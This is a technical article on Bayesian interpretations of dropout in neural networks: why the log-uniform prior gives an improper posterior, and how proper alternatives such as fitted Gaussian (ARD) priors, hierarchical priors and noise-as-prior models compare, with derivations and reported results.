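An improper prior can be useful without describing anyone's beliefs, as long as it produces a proper posterior. In papers from 2017 and 2018, Hron and colleagues argue that the log-uniform prior generally does not produce one.

### How an improper prior can work

An improper prior, one with infinite mass, can still give a proper posterior. Suppose that a weight w has a constant prior density over the whole real line and that a measurement y comes from N(w, 1). This prior is improper, but the likelihood integrates to 1 over w, so the posterior is N(y, 1). Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, discusses a less trivial case, a model of several groups (such as schools) whose effects vary with an unknown standard deviation. A uniform prior on that standard deviation is improper, but the posterior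 is proper if there are at least three groups.

The posterior is valid only if p(D), the integral of likelihood times prior, is finite when the constant c in the prior is a finite positive number. An improper prior meets this condition if the likelihood is small enough wherever the prior has infinite mass. The log-uniform prior c/|w| has infinite mass both near zero and in the tails. Its mass between ε and 1 is c·log(1/ε), which grows without limit as ε approaches zero, and its mass between 1 and M is c·log M, which grows without limit as M increases. Other densities of the form 1/|w|ᵏ have infinite mass at only one end, in the tails if k < 1 and near zero if k > 1.

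### The mass near zero

The proof that the posterior is improper needs one assumption, that for some weight w the likelihood is continuous and positive at w = 0. Let r be half the likelihood at that point. By continuity, the likelihood exceeds r on some interval from −δ to δ, so with the other weights held fixed,

∫ p(D | w) (c/|w|) dw > r ∫₋δ^δ (c/|w|) dw = ∞.

Integrating over the other weights adds up infinite quantities, so p(D) is infinite as well.

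Ordinary networks meet this assumption. Setting one weight to zero removes one connection, and a softmax classifier without that connection still gives every label a positive probability. Regression with Gaussian outputs likewise gives every target a positive density. More data do not make the posterior valid. If each of 1,000 labels has probability ½ at w = 0, the likelihood there is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but the prior's infinite mass near zero multiplied by 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is still infinite.

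Statisticians had met the same problem in other models. Gelman points out that a uniform prior on the logarithm of the group-level standard deviation gives an improper posterior, because the data can never rule out a value of zero. Dixit and Roy (2020), in *Posterior Impropriety of some Sparse Bayesian Learning Models*, proved a similar result for the relevance vector machine, a regression method that gives each coefficient a Gaussian prior with its own unknown precision λ (the inverse of the variance). If the prior on λ is proportional to λᵃ⁻¹, the posterior can be proper only for a between −½ and 0. The upper limit arises because averaging over λ gives each coefficient β a prior density proportional to 1/|β|²ᵃ⁺¹, which has finite mass near zero only if a is negative. One popular choice, a = 0, gives the log-uniform prior, so its posterior is improper.

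An improper posterior makes the usual summaries meaningless. The posterior density is unbounded at w = 0, so a MAP estimate would set the weight to zero even if the network's predictions depended on it. The posterior mean is undefined. The identity behind the variational lower bound also fails, because log p(D) is infinite while the bound is finite. Every q is infinitely far from the posterior, so raising the bound doesn't bring q any closer to it.

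Dixit and Roy warn that samples drawn for an improper posterior can look perfectly reasonable, so only theoretical analysis can detect the problem. Gradient descent on the dropout objective does not reveal the problem either.

### The mass in the tail

Hron and colleagues show that the large weights can cause trouble too, using logistic regression with a single weight. This model gives the label y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣʷ). After one observation with x = 1 and y = 1, the likelihood rises towards 1 as w grows, so for any positive k the mass above k is

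∫ₖ^∞ (c/w) · 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) dw > c/(1 + e⁻ᵏ) · ∫ₖ^∞ dw/w = ∞.

More data can make the mass in the tails finite. For example, a second observation with x = 1 and y = 0 makes the likelihood fall exponentially in both directions. But the likelihood at w = 0 is then ¼, so the mass near zero is still infinite.

In a neural network, the tail can persist however much data there is. If a classifier labels every training example correctly, scaling up its last layer pushes the likelihood towards 1, and the log-uniform prior does not counteract this scaling.

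### Cutting the prior to a finite range

The obvious repair is to restrict |w| to a range from m to M, which makes the prior proper. *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise* (Neklyudov, Molchanov and colleagues, 2017) does this for a related model, which puts the log-uniform prior on the noise that multiplies each unit. The noise has a log-normal approximate posterior, meaning that its logarithm is Gaussian. Without a cut-off, the prior term is a constant minus log σ, where σ is the standard deviation of that Gaussian. Training can then lower the term without limit by increasing σ, until the noise carries no information about the data. A finite range prevents this, and the paper justifies using one because computers can represent only numbers within certain limits.

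Hron and colleagues reply that a cut-off is harmless only if the posterior settles down as the range widens. Otherwise the range is itself a prior assumption, which someone has to defend. Their test case is again logistic regression after one observation with x = 1 and y = 1. The likelihoods at w and −w add up to exactly 1, which makes the integrals easy, and the posterior mean is

[h(M) + h(−M) − h(m) − h(−m)] / log(M/m), where h(x) = log(1 + eˣ).

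For large M and small m this is close to (M − 1.39)/log(M/m). Kingma and colleagues give the range of single-precision numbers as 2⁻⁸ to 2⁸, which yields 254.6/11.09, or about 23. Their range for double precision, 2⁻¹¹ to 2¹¹, yields about 134. The actual single-precision range is far wider and yields a mean of about 2 × 10³⁶. The table also lists the posterior standard deviation and the probability that the averaged model gives to y = 1 at two inputs.

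| Range of \|w\| | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Prediction at x = 1 | Prediction at x = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁸ to 2⁸ | 23 | 49 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 2⁻¹¹ to 2¹¹ | 134 | 346 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ to 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.9 × 10³⁶ | 1.8 × 10³⁷ | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The estimates from a single observation thus differ by 35 orders of magnitude, although only the number format changed. The predictions at x = 1 barely change, because all three ranges are symmetric on a logarithmic scale. About half of the posterior mass is on weights too small to affect the label, which give a probability of ½, and about half is on weights large enough to determine it, so the average is close to 0.75. At x = 0.01, only weights above about 100 matter, and a wider range contains more of them, so the prediction depends on the range.

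If the range is asymmetric, the mean can take almost any value. With M fixed at 2⁸, lowering m to 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ reduces the mean from 23 to 2.7, and lowering it to about 10⁻¹⁰⁸ reduces the mean to 1. Hron and colleagues construct sequences of ranges that widen to cover the whole real line while the mean tends to zero, to any chosen positive number or to infinity.

But a single observation is an extreme case, and more data can make the cut-off unimportant. With 100 observations at x = 1, of which 90 have y = 1, the likelihood peaks at w = log 9, about 2.2, where it is about 10¹⁶ times as high as at zero. Even under the full single-precision range, the posterior mass around the peak is roughly 10¹³ times the mass near zero, so changing the number format would make no practical difference. The repair therefore fails mainly for weights that the data barely constrain. Large networks have many such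 weights, and sparse variational dropout relies on this to remove most weights.

Variational training is also much less sensitive to the cut-off than the exact posterior. In the model of Neklyudov and colleagues, the width of the range enters the prior term as the logarithm of log(M/m), plus corrections that matter only when q reaches the edges. Widening the range therefore mostly adds a constant to the objective, which has no effect on training. This is convenient in practice, but because the objective hardly changes with the cut-off and the exact posterior depends on it strongly, training can't be approximating that posterior accurately.

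### Shared noise and the thin set

Shared noise, which ordinary Gaussian dropout uses, has a separate problem that changing the prior does not remove. Under shared noise, the weights that leave one input vary only along a line. If two such weights have trained values −1 and 1, every draw has the form (−s, s). Any prior with a density, Gaussian or otherwise, gives that line probability zero.

The KL divergence from q to the prior is finite only if q gives no probability to any set that has none under the prior. Here q gives probability 1 to the line, which has prior probability 0. By the usual convention, stated in *Beyond Global Divergences* (2026), the divergence is then infinite. Hron and colleagues called it infinite in 2017 and undefined in 2018, but in either case no choice of θ makes it finite, so a program can't minimise it.

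If q also has a little Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ across the line, the divergence is finite, but every tenfold reduction in τ adds log 10, or about 2.3, so the divergence becomes infinite as τ goes to zero. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, 999,000 directions have no noise, so each tenfold reduction in τ adds about 2.3 million.

Bernoulli dropout has the same defect in a more extreme form, since each row of weights is either zero or equal to θ and q sits on isolated points. Gal and Ghahramani proposed replacing the points with narrow Gaussians, and Gal later proposed placing both q and the prior on a common grid of values. Hron and colleagues proved that the two approaches lead to the same objective. The divergence grows to infinity in both, but the growing part is the same for every q of the same type. After subtracting it, what remains is

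QKL(q ‖ p) = E_q log(q/p),

where the density of q is measured along its thin set (for a line, per unit of length) and p is the ordinary density of the prior. They named this quantity the quasi-KL divergence. It equals the KL divergence from q to the prior restricted to the thin set, minus the logarithm of the prior's integral over that set. Minimising it thus also favours thin sets that pass through regions where p is high. When the target is a Gaussian in many dimensions and q a Gaussian confined to fewer, the best q lies along the directions in which the target varies most, which is the solution of principal component analysis.

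With shared Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior of variance 1, the quasi-KL divergence for a row of weights θ is

(1 + α)‖θ‖²/2 − log‖θ‖ + terms without θ,

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the row. It is smallest when ‖θ‖ = 1/√(1 + α), which is 0.89 at α = 0.25. Independent noise pulls each single weight towards 0.89, whereas here the same target applies to the whole row. In a row of 1,000 equal weights, that is about 0.03 each, so the penalty acts much like weight decay.

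The quasi-KL divergence can be negative, so the corresponding objective is no longer a lower bound on log p(D). Choosing the prior variance by maximising that objective may therefore favour priors that suit the thin set rather than the data. Hron and colleagues suggest that this might explain why users of Bernoulli dropout usually have to tune the prior on validation data. They leave open whether the best q under the quasi-KL divergence approximates the posterior well. Their proof assumes a proper prior with a bounded density, so it does not apply to the log-uniform prior.

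### A prior on the noise scales only

Kingma and colleagues treated only the scales sᵢ as random for shared noise, and Neklyudov and colleagues did the same for their log-normal noise. This avoids the thin set and leaves θ as ordinary parameters.

The prior on the scales must still give a proper posterior. Setting sᵢ to zero switches off one input, but the network still gives the data a positive probability, so the earlier proof also rules out a log-uniform prior on sᵢ. A proper prior works, and the simplest is N(1, α), which equals q and makes the prior term zero. Gaussian dropout with fixed α then maximises a valid lower bound on the likelihood of a model with built-in noise.

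Hron and colleagues object that this leaves θ without regularisation and could lead to considerable overfitting. In the example layer, a prior on 1,000 scales places no restriction on a million weights. The prior term indeed doesn't involve θ, but the expected log-likelihood still contains the noise. The MNIST results of Srivastava and colleagues for dropout without a weight penalty show that such a network can generalise well. Overfitting is therefore a risk, but its size depends on how strongly the noise restrains the weights.

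### Penalised maximum likelihood

With independent noise and the log-uniform prior, the training objective is finite even though the posterior cannot be normalized. The posterior's mass near zero involves the integral of 1/|w|, which is infinite. The prior term in the objective involves the average of log|w| under q, which is finite because the logarithm grows so slowly near zero. For example, the integral of |log w| from 0 to 1 is 1.

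The Gaussian shape of q gives further protection because it limits how widely log|w| can spread. According to Kingma and colleagues, the prior term falls as the entropy of log|w| under q rises, so it favours distributions that spread over many orders of magnitude. A log-normal distribution can spread without limit, which caused the runaway noise that Neklyudov and colleagues avoided with a cut-off. With a Gaussian, the distribution of log|w| approaches a fixed shape as α grows, and the prior term levels off.

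Hron and colleagues therefore propose to read the method as penalised maximum likelihood. Training maximises the expected log-likelihood minus a penalty that decreases as α grows and is constant when α is fixed. An infinite constant has no gradient, and the noise remains in the expected log-likelihood, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion from the infinite divergence, that variational dropout reduces to a maximum likelihood estimate that can't prevent overfitting, is too strong.

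*Variational Bayesian dropout* calls the faults of the log-uniform prior "generally irredeemable", and *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still describes them as beyond remedy. This criticism applies to the prior, not to Gaussian dropout itself. Kharitonov and colleagues and Liu and colleagues proposed proper priors for Gaussian dropout instead.

If the objective is read as a penalised likelihood, the weight of the penalty relative to the data is a hyperparameter to tune, whereas Bayes' rule would set it to 1. Kingma and colleagues had already divided the prior term by three in one variant with learned noise, and that variant beat the other dropout methods in their comparison.

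The uncertainty estimates also lose their usual meaning, since there is no proper posterior for q to approximate. Even with a proper prior, the spread of q would be a poor measure of what the data had revealed if α were fixed. With α = 1, for example, each weight's standard deviation equals the magnitude of its mean whether the network has seen a hundred examples or a million, whereas a true posterior would normally narrow as data accumulate.

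Predictive performance doesn't depend on the interpretation, because the trained weights are the same under either reading, and so are the predictions from averaging many noisy networks. One can check on held-out data, without any posterior, whether those predictions are accurate and whether events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time.

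## Proper priors that reproduce dropout, and their variance

The log-uniform prior fails because it is improper, so the natural fix is a proper prior that gives the same training objective. The obvious candidate is the Gaussian prior behind weight decay. It gives the same trained weights as dropout if its variance is fitted separately to each weight, but not if the variance is fixed.

### A Gaussian prior with a fixed variance

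Putting the dropout variance αθ² into the formula for the divergence between two Gaussians gives the prior term

½ [ (1 + α)θ²/s² − 1 − log(αθ²/s²) ],

where s² is the prior variance. Its slope in θ is

(1 + α)θ/s² − 1/θ.

The part with s² is weight decay. The part −1/θ, which comes from the entropy of q, pushes the weight away from zero. The two parts balance at

|θ| = s/√(1 + α),

where the mean square of the noisy weight, (1 + α)θ², equals the prior variance.

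A fixed prior can therefore distort training badly. Common initialisation schemes give the weights of a layer with 1,000 inputs a standard deviation of about 0.03. For a weight of that size, with s = 1 and α = 0.25, the decay part of the slope is about 0.04 and the outward part is about 33. The prior term would push the weight towards 0.89, about thirty times its size. A smaller s lowers this value, but the prior term is still infinite at θ = 0, so a weight that moves continuously can't pass through zero and change its sign.

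### Fitting the variance to each weight

The prior term depends on θ and s only through the ratio θ²/s². If s can follow θ, it can keep the ratio at its best value, and the term takes the same minimum for every θ. Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives

s² = (1 + α)θ².

The first two terms in the bracket then cancel, which leaves

½ log(1 + 1/α).

This is about 2.31 per weight at α = 0.01, 0.80 at α = 0.25 and 0.35 at α = 1. It does not depend on θ, so at fixed α the objective is the same as for Gaussian dropout with independent noise.

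Empirical Bayes means choosing the parameters of a prior by fitting them to the data. Automatic relevance determination (ARD), which David MacKay and Radford Neal developed for neural networks in the 1990s, is the version that gives every weight or every input its own variance. If the fitted variance of an input shrinks to zero, the prior fixes the corresponding weights at zero and the input no longer affects the model's output, hence the name. Kharitonov and colleagues applied ARD to the dropout posterior. They credit the more general formula, ½ log(1 + θ²/σ²), to Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla, who derived it for linear models.

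This prior changes with θ, so the argument that only the log-uniform prior works does not apply to it. Under the fitted Gaussian, the average log-density of the weight is

E_q log p(w) = −log|θ| − ½ log(2πe(1 + α)),

which exactly cancels the log|θ| from the entropy of q. No single Gaussian resembles 1/|w|, but the whole family does. The zero-mean Gaussian with the highest density at a given w is the one with s = |w|, and its density there is 0.242/|w|. The log-uniform density is thus the upper envelope of all zero-mean Gaussians, and letting each weight choose its own Gaussian has nearly the same effect as using the envelope itself.

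The two prior terms are not quite equal. If the arbitrary constant of the log-uniform prior is 0.242, its prior term is lower than the fitted Gaussian's by

½ log(1 + α) − E log|ε|, with ε ~ N(1, α).

This difference is zero when α is very small and rises to about 0.64 when α is very large. It has no effect when α is fixed, but if training also adjusts α, the log-uniform prior favors high noise slightly more.

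### The two priors compared in training

The objectives agree at fixed α, so an experiment can distinguish the priors only if training adjusts α. Kharitonov and colleagues therefore compared their method with the sparse variational dropout of Molchanov and colleagues, which uses the log-uniform prior and a separate α for each weight. They trained both for 200 epochs from the same random initial weights, then removed every weight whose mean was below 0.01 in absolute value. Compression is the total number of weights divided by the number remaining. The margins are standard deviations over five random seeds.

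| Data set and network | Prior | Test error (%) | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | Log-uniform | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 136 ± 8 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | Fitted Gaussian | 0.76 ± 0.09 | 132 ± 13 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | Log-uniform | 8.08 ± 0.27 | 38 ± 1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | Fitted Gaussian | 7.75 ± 0.28 | 34 ± 1 |

The differences in error are about one standard deviation or less, except on CIFAR-10, where the difference is slightly larger. Compression on CIFAR-10 differs clearly and in the expected direction, because the log-uniform prior encourages high noise more and so removes more weights. Both methods needed the prior term multiplied by 0.05 on CIFAR-10 to avoid underfitting, so neither of those runs maximised a true variational lower bound.

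Kharitonov and colleagues also tried a prior on the prior, known as a hyperprior. They gave each precision 1/s² a gamma distribution with parameters a and b and fitted the precision by maximising the bound plus the log-density of the hyperprior. With a = 1 and b = 0 this is ordinary ARD. With a between 0.505 and 0.52 and a tiny b, they obtained better trade-offs on CIFAR-10 without the factor of 0.05:

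| a | Test error (%) | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 7.46 ± 0.24 | 52 ± 1 |
| 0.510 | 7.65 ± 0.25 | 85 ± 1 |
| 0.515 | 7.88 ± 0.13 | 114 ± 1 |
| 0.520 | 7.94 ± 0.18 | 136 ± 2 |

The improvement comes with the loss of the link to dropout. With b = 0, substituting σ² = αθ² into their formula gives an objective containing the term (2 − 2a) log|θ|, which vanishes only at a = 1. At a = 0.505 the coefficient is 0.99, so at a given α the objective favours large weights almost as strongly as it would under a constant prior. In these runs Kharitonov and colleagues also capped the standard deviation of each weight at about 0.018, so the preference for large weights could not increase the noise beyond that limit.

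### How little the fitted prior constrains

A prior with one free variance per weight has as many parameters as the network. The fitted prior adapts to each weight, so at α = 0.25 the trained value always lies 0.89 prior standard deviations from zero. Weights of 1,000 and 0.001 both incur a KL penalty of 0.80 nats. One may reasonably object that such a prior does not favor any weight value over another.

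The objection is too strong for ARD in general. Suppose a single measurement y of a weight w has Gaussian error with variance 1. Under the prior N(0, s²), the marginal distribution of y is N(0, 1 + s²), and the value of s² that makes y most probable is y² − 1 if |y| exceeds 1 and zero otherwise. Fitting s² therefore removes a weight whose measurement could easily be error. Dropout with α = 0.25 instead maximises −½[(y − θ)² + αθ²], which gives θ = 0.8y for every y.

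| Measurement y | Exact ARD: s² | Exact ARD: posterior mean | Dropout: fitted s² | Dropout: θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

For the larger measurement, exact ARD and dropout nearly agree, and the variational lower bound at s² = 3.2 is only 0.01 below the true log marginal likelihood. For the smaller one, exact ARD discards the weight, whereas dropout shrinks it by the same factor of 0.8, and the bound is 0.63 too low. With α fixed, then, automatic relevance determination does not determine which weights are relevant, because the fitted variance follows θ, and θ depends only on the likelihood and the noise.

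Sharing one variance among several weights would restore some constraint. If D weights share s², its best value is (1 + α) times their mean square, and the prior term becomes

(D/2) log(1 + 1/α) + (D/2) log(A/G),

where A and G are the arithmetic and geometric means of the θ². The extra part is zero when all the weights have the same magnitude and positive otherwise. For two weights of 0.1 and 1 it is 1.62. Doubling every weight leaves it unchanged, so it favours equal magnitudes without favouring small ones. But it also has a slope in θ, so training with it is no longer dropout. The conflict is unavoidable, since a prior reproduces dropout only if it exerts no force on θ.

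The fitted Gaussian does provide a valid interpretation, because for any positive variances the prior and a classifier's posterior are proper and the objective is a true lower bound on log p(D). The optimised bound is still not a fair score for the model, because it has no penalty for fitting a million variances to the data, one per weight.

### A uniform distribution over the variance

Liu and colleagues objected to fitting s² directly, arguing that a prior should not depend on the data. They treated s² as unknown, gave it a uniform prior between two limits, and approximated its posterior by a single point. The best point is again (1 + α)θ² and the prior term is again ½ log(1 + 1/α), so their method, variational Bayesian dropout, has the same objective as that of Kharitonov and colleagues.

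The extra layer also adds a divergence from the point posterior on s² to its uniform prior. This divergence is infinite, as it is for shared noise and a prior with a density, because a uniform distribution gives any single point probability zero. Liu and colleagues instead give it as the logarithm of the length of the prior's interval, a constant that training can ignore. Replacing the point with an interval of width δ makes the divergence finite, at log(length/δ). If the range of variances has length 1 and δ is 0.001, this adds 6.9 per weight, compared with 0.80 from dropout at α = 0.25. Training doesn't change, but the bound becomes very loose.

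A point estimate of the variance also hides what the prior is. Kharitonov and colleagues obtain plain ARD from a flat prior on the precision, and Liu and colleagues from a flat prior on the variance. These are different priors, as averaging over s² to find the implied prior on the weight makes plain:

| Quantity with a flat prior | Implied prior on the weight |
|---|---|
| Variance s², up to a large limit B | Nearly constant for \|w\| far below √B |
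| Logarithm of the variance | Proportional to 1/\|w\| |
| Precision 1/s² | Proportional to 1/\|w\|³ |

Only the prior in the middle row, which is again the log-uniform prior, cancels the entropy of q. The bound favours large weights under the near-constant prior and small weights under 1/|w|³. The hierarchical prior of Liu and colleagues is proper, but it reproduces dropout only because a point estimate replaces the average.

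Liu and colleagues report large gains from it. They compared it with the original variational dropout of Kingma and colleagues, which uses the log-uniform prior, and with Gaussian dropout with fixed noise. The table gives test errors in percent.

| Task | No dropout | Gaussian noise, fixed α | Log-uniform prior | Hierarchical prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 units per layer | 1.80 | 1.70 | 1.69 | 1.56 |
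| MNIST, 1,060 units per layer | 1.71 | 1.62 | 1.63 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, smallest network | 48.34 | 46.52 | 44.12 | 39.50 |
| CIFAR-10, largest network | 47.56 | 42.79 | 42.60 | 38.52 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 22.01 | 20.22 | 19.74 | 17.46 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the prior being proper, but that can't be the direct cause, because training uses only the slope of the prior term. Any effect of the prior must come from how that slope varies with α. When Kharitonov and colleagues compared the same two functions of α, with the same treatment of each weight, the priors performed about equally. The gains probably come more from other differences between the implementations. Liu and colleagues also report no error margins, and their networks were weak, with errors on CIFAR-10 about five times those of Kharitonov and colleagues.

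In pruning experiments, the gains were smaller and less consistent. On a small fully connected network for MNIST, the hierarchical prior reached an error of 1.67% at a compression ratio of 66, against 1.94% at 68 for the log-uniform prior. On a convolutional network, the hierarchical prior reached 0.74% at 198 and the log-uniform prior 0.75% at 280, which favours the log-uniform prior if compression is the aim.

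### A prior that copies the posterior

Fitting a variance is only one way to make a prior follow θ. *Neural Variational Dropout Processes* builds θ into both distributions. The method is for few-shot learning, in which a system must solve a new task from a handful of examples. All tasks share the weights θ, and a second network reads the examples and predicts a dropout rate P for each weight. Without the usual rescaling by 1/(1−P), the approximate posterior of a weight is

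N( (1 − P)θ, P(1 − P)θ² ).

The prior is the same expression with another rate P̂, which the second network predicts from all the data of the task rather than from the handful. Both means and both standard deviations are proportional to θ, so changing θ stretches the two distributions equally, and the divergence between them stays the same:

½ [ (v + (P̂ − P)²)/v̂ − 1 − log(v/v̂) ], with v = P(1 − P) and v̂ = P̂(1 − P̂).

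If the rate predicted from the handful of examples is 0.5 and the rate predicted from the full data is 0.2, the prior term is 0.34 per weight, and it is zero when the two rates agree. It therefore trains the second network to predict from a few examples the rate it would predict from many, and does not push θ toward any value.

This is a prior only in a loose sense, because it depends on the same data that the likelihood scores. The results are also hard to attribute to the prior. On miniImageNet, an image classification benchmark, the accuracy with one example per class was 54.06 ± 1.86%, against 53.40 ± 1.82% for VERSA, a method that predicts the weights directly. A more direct test added the same kind of prior to neural processes, which represent a task by a random vector instead of by random weights. On simulated functions, the average log-likelihood rose from 0.19 (standard deviation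 1.87) to 0.48 (standard deviation 0.77) for the basic version and stayed at 0.70 for a stronger version.

### Fixed Gaussian priors and weight decay

Gal and Ghahramani kept the Gaussian prior fixed, which adds weight decay to dropout. They derived this prior from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Averaging over many random hidden units approximates the covariance of such a process, and in this approximation the units' weights have standard normal distributions. A network with dropout is then an approximate posterior for a stack of Gaussian processes.

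The details of the prior term are in *KL condition*, an appendix to Gal's doctoral thesis. Under Bernoulli dropout, a row of weights is zero with probability p and some vector m otherwise, and narrow Gaussians stand in for the two points. If the row is long, the two Gaussians hardly overlap, and their entropy doesn't depend on m. The only part of the prior term that does is the average squared length of the row, (1 − p)‖m‖², divided by 2s². Dividing by the number of examples N and the precision τ of the regression outputs gives a weight decay coefficient of

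λ = (1 − p) / (2Nτs²).

With p = 0.5, s = 1, τ = 1 and 60,000 examples, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. This report scales θ so that m = θ/(1 − p), which makes the penalty (1 + α)‖θ‖²/(2s²), the same quadratic term as for Gaussian noise.

*On Modern Deep Learning and Variational Inference*, by Gal and Ghahramani, extends the argument from Bernoulli noise to multiplicative noise from N(1, 1), and states that the prior term again yields an L2 penalty, or weight decay. For shared noise, this omits a term, −log‖θ‖, which pushes the row outwards. The term arises because Gaussian noise spreads a row along a line, and a longer row spreads further, whereas Bernoulli noise has two outcomes per row however long the row is. At α = 1, the outward push is 6% as strong as the decay for a row of length 3s, and the two cancel for a row of length 0.71s. The extension is therefore accurate only for long rows. For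 independent noise it fails, because each weight has its own logarithm.

A fixed prior of this kind matters less as the amount of data grows. For linear regression with a standard normal prior, *Deep Insights*, a chapter of the same thesis, separates the likelihood terms from the prior terms. For each weight, the prior adds (1 + α)θ² to the squared error, and the noise adds αθ² times the sum of that input's squares over all examples. With 1,000 examples, inputs of mean square 1 and α = 0.25, the coefficients of θ² are 1.25 and 250. The prior's share is large only when an input is nearly always zero or there are few examples.

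*Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks* (Yuan, Li and Kuruoglu, 2025) extended the argument to networks that add Gaussian noise to each weight. The argument is simpler in this case because the size of the noise doesn't depend on the weight, so the prior term is exactly weight decay plus a constant. On eight small regression data sets, fixed additive noise had a lower error than Bernoulli dropout on six, mostly by about one standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 71.08 ± 0.79% with fixed additive noise, 70.79 ± 0.71% with Bernoulli dropout and 72.05 ± 0.29% with no noise. All the networks in the CIFAR-10 test used the same weight decay, so it compares kinds of noise and does not test the prior.

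### Why fitting the variance fails for shared noise

Fitting the prior variance s², as Kharitonov and colleagues did for independent noise, fails for Bernoulli dropout. *Deep Insights* explains that the narrow Gaussians that stand in for the two points have an artificially small variance, and the lower bound improves if the prior is narrow too. Maximising the bound over s² therefore selects a tiny prior variance, which forces all the weights to zero, and the network predicts the average of the training targets for every input. The remedies in *Deep Insights* are to tune the prior on validation data or to use the common grid of values, which removes the artificial variance from the bound.

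For shared Gaussian noise the obstacle is a matter of counting. A row of K weights has K dimensions, but its noise has only one. Once the infinite constant is gone, the entropy contributes a single log‖θ‖. A Gaussian prior with one fitted variance for the row contributes K log‖θ‖ to the penalty, since its density in K dimensions falls as its width to the power K. What remains is

(K − 1) log‖θ‖,

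which falls without limit as the row shrinks to zero. For a row of 1,000 weights, the coefficient is 999. No likelihood can outweigh an infinite reward, so the best value of the objective is at θ = 0. The terms cancel only when K = 1, a unit that feeds a single output.

Dropout can therefore be interpreted as ARD only when the noise is independent. Kharitonov and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that their objective matches Gaussian dropout if the dependencies between output units are ignored. For shared noise, a proper prior on the noise scales remains the simplest interpretation.

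### Noise as part of the prior

All these interpretations place the noise in the approximate posterior. Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth (2018), in *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior*, place it in the prior instead. Let z be a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance s², and let ξ be an independent random variable. Given ξ, the product ξz is Gaussian with variance s²ξ². Averaging over ξ gives a scale mixture, which is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. So a network with a Gaussian prior on its weights and random noise multiplying its activations is the same model as a noise-free network with a scale-mixture prior on its weights. The equivalence is exact and holds for any nonlinearity, because the noise is applied before the nonlinearity.

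With shared noise, one ξ multiplies all the weights that leave an input, so the prior widens or narrows whole rows together, as in ARD with one variance per input. If a row appears unimportant given the data, all its weights shrink together. Independent noise removes this link between the weights in a row, and Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that this may be why DropConnect has been less popular than dropout.

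The distribution of the noise determines the shape of the prior. Bernoulli noise gives a *spike-and-slab* prior, under which a weight is exactly zero with some probability and Gaussian otherwise. Rayleigh noise gives the Laplace prior, and half-Cauchy noise gives the horseshoe, a prior with heavy tails and a sharp peak at zero. Noise from N(1, α) gives a prior with heavier tails than a Gaussian. At α = 0.25 its kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, is about 5.2, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Its density is infinite at zero, because ξ can be arbitrarily close to zero, but it rises only like log(1/|w|). The area under this peak is finite, so the prior is proper, unlike the log-uniform prior, whose density rises like 1/|w|.

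The training objective then approximates a MAP estimate. The log-posterior of the weights z, with the noise averaged out, is

log E_ξ p(D | z, ξ) − (1/(2s²)) Σ z² + constant.

The logarithm is concave, so the log of an average is at least the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality). Moving the logarithm inside the expectation gives the lower bound

E_ξ log p(D | z, ξ) − (1/(2s²)) Σ z²,

which is dropout training with weight decay. Letting s² grow without limit removes the weight decay, but it also makes the prior improper, since the Gaussian part becomes flat. Under this interpretation, too, plain dropout has no proper prior on the weights.

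The accuracy of the approximation depends on the gap in Jensen's inequality, which can be large. Suppose the noise has two equally likely values, one giving every training label a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5. For one example, the log of the average is −0.36 and the average of the logs is −0.40. With 100 examples, which all share the same noise value under the prior, the two quantities become −11.2 and −39.9. The noise value that fits best dominates the exact objective, as in any Bayesian model with enough data, whereas the dropout objective still gives equal weight to the log-likelihood under the worse value.

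The same issue affects an advantage that Nalisnick and colleagues claim for treating the noise as a prior. Critics of variational dropout point out that its noise does not shrink with more data, though a posterior's spread should. A prior, by contrast, is supposed to stay fixed. But predictions should use the posterior over the noise, which does narrow with more data. Sampling fresh noise at test time would amount to predicting from the prior on the scales.

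Nalisnick and colleagues tried to close the gap with an importance-weighted objective. It draws several noise values and gives more weight to those that explain the data better, so that the objective approaches the log of the average as the number of draws grows. A tail-adaptive variant sets the weights by rank. They tested both on seven regression data sets from the public UCI repository. The importance-weighted objective had a lower test error than ordinary dropout on six of the seven, and the tail-adaptive variant had the lowest of all on five. On Concrete, for example, the root-mean-square error was 4.81 with ordinary dropout, 4.05 with importance weights and 3.94 with tail-adaptive weights.

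These gains may not come from the tighter bound. The errors for ordinary dropout are copied from Gal and Ghahramani's experiments, so they come from separate training runs. On the Energy data set, the dropout rate was only 0.005 and nearly all of the ten importance weights were close to one tenth, the weight every draw has in ordinary dropout, so the two objectives were almost the same. The error still fell from 1.09 to 0.97.

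A further experiment replaced dropout with explicit shrinkage priors. The networks had two hidden layers and a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. In the ARD version, the weights that leave each unit shared a prior variance. The paper also introduced *automatic depth determination* (ADD), in which all the weights of a layer share one prior variance, so that training can switch off the layer. Each variance had an inverse-gamma hyperprior, and training alternated between updating the variances by a formula and updating the weights by gradient steps. The table gives root-mean-square errors on the test data. The dropout results are again copied from earlier work.

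| Data set | Dropout | ARD | ARD and ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.80 ± 0.13 | 2.16 ± 0.20 | 2.37 ± 0.18 |
| Concrete | 4.50 ± 0.18 | 3.81 ± 0.28 | 3.76 ± 0.23 |
| Energy | 0.47 ± 0.01 | 0.85 ± 0.01 | 0.85 ± 0.08 |
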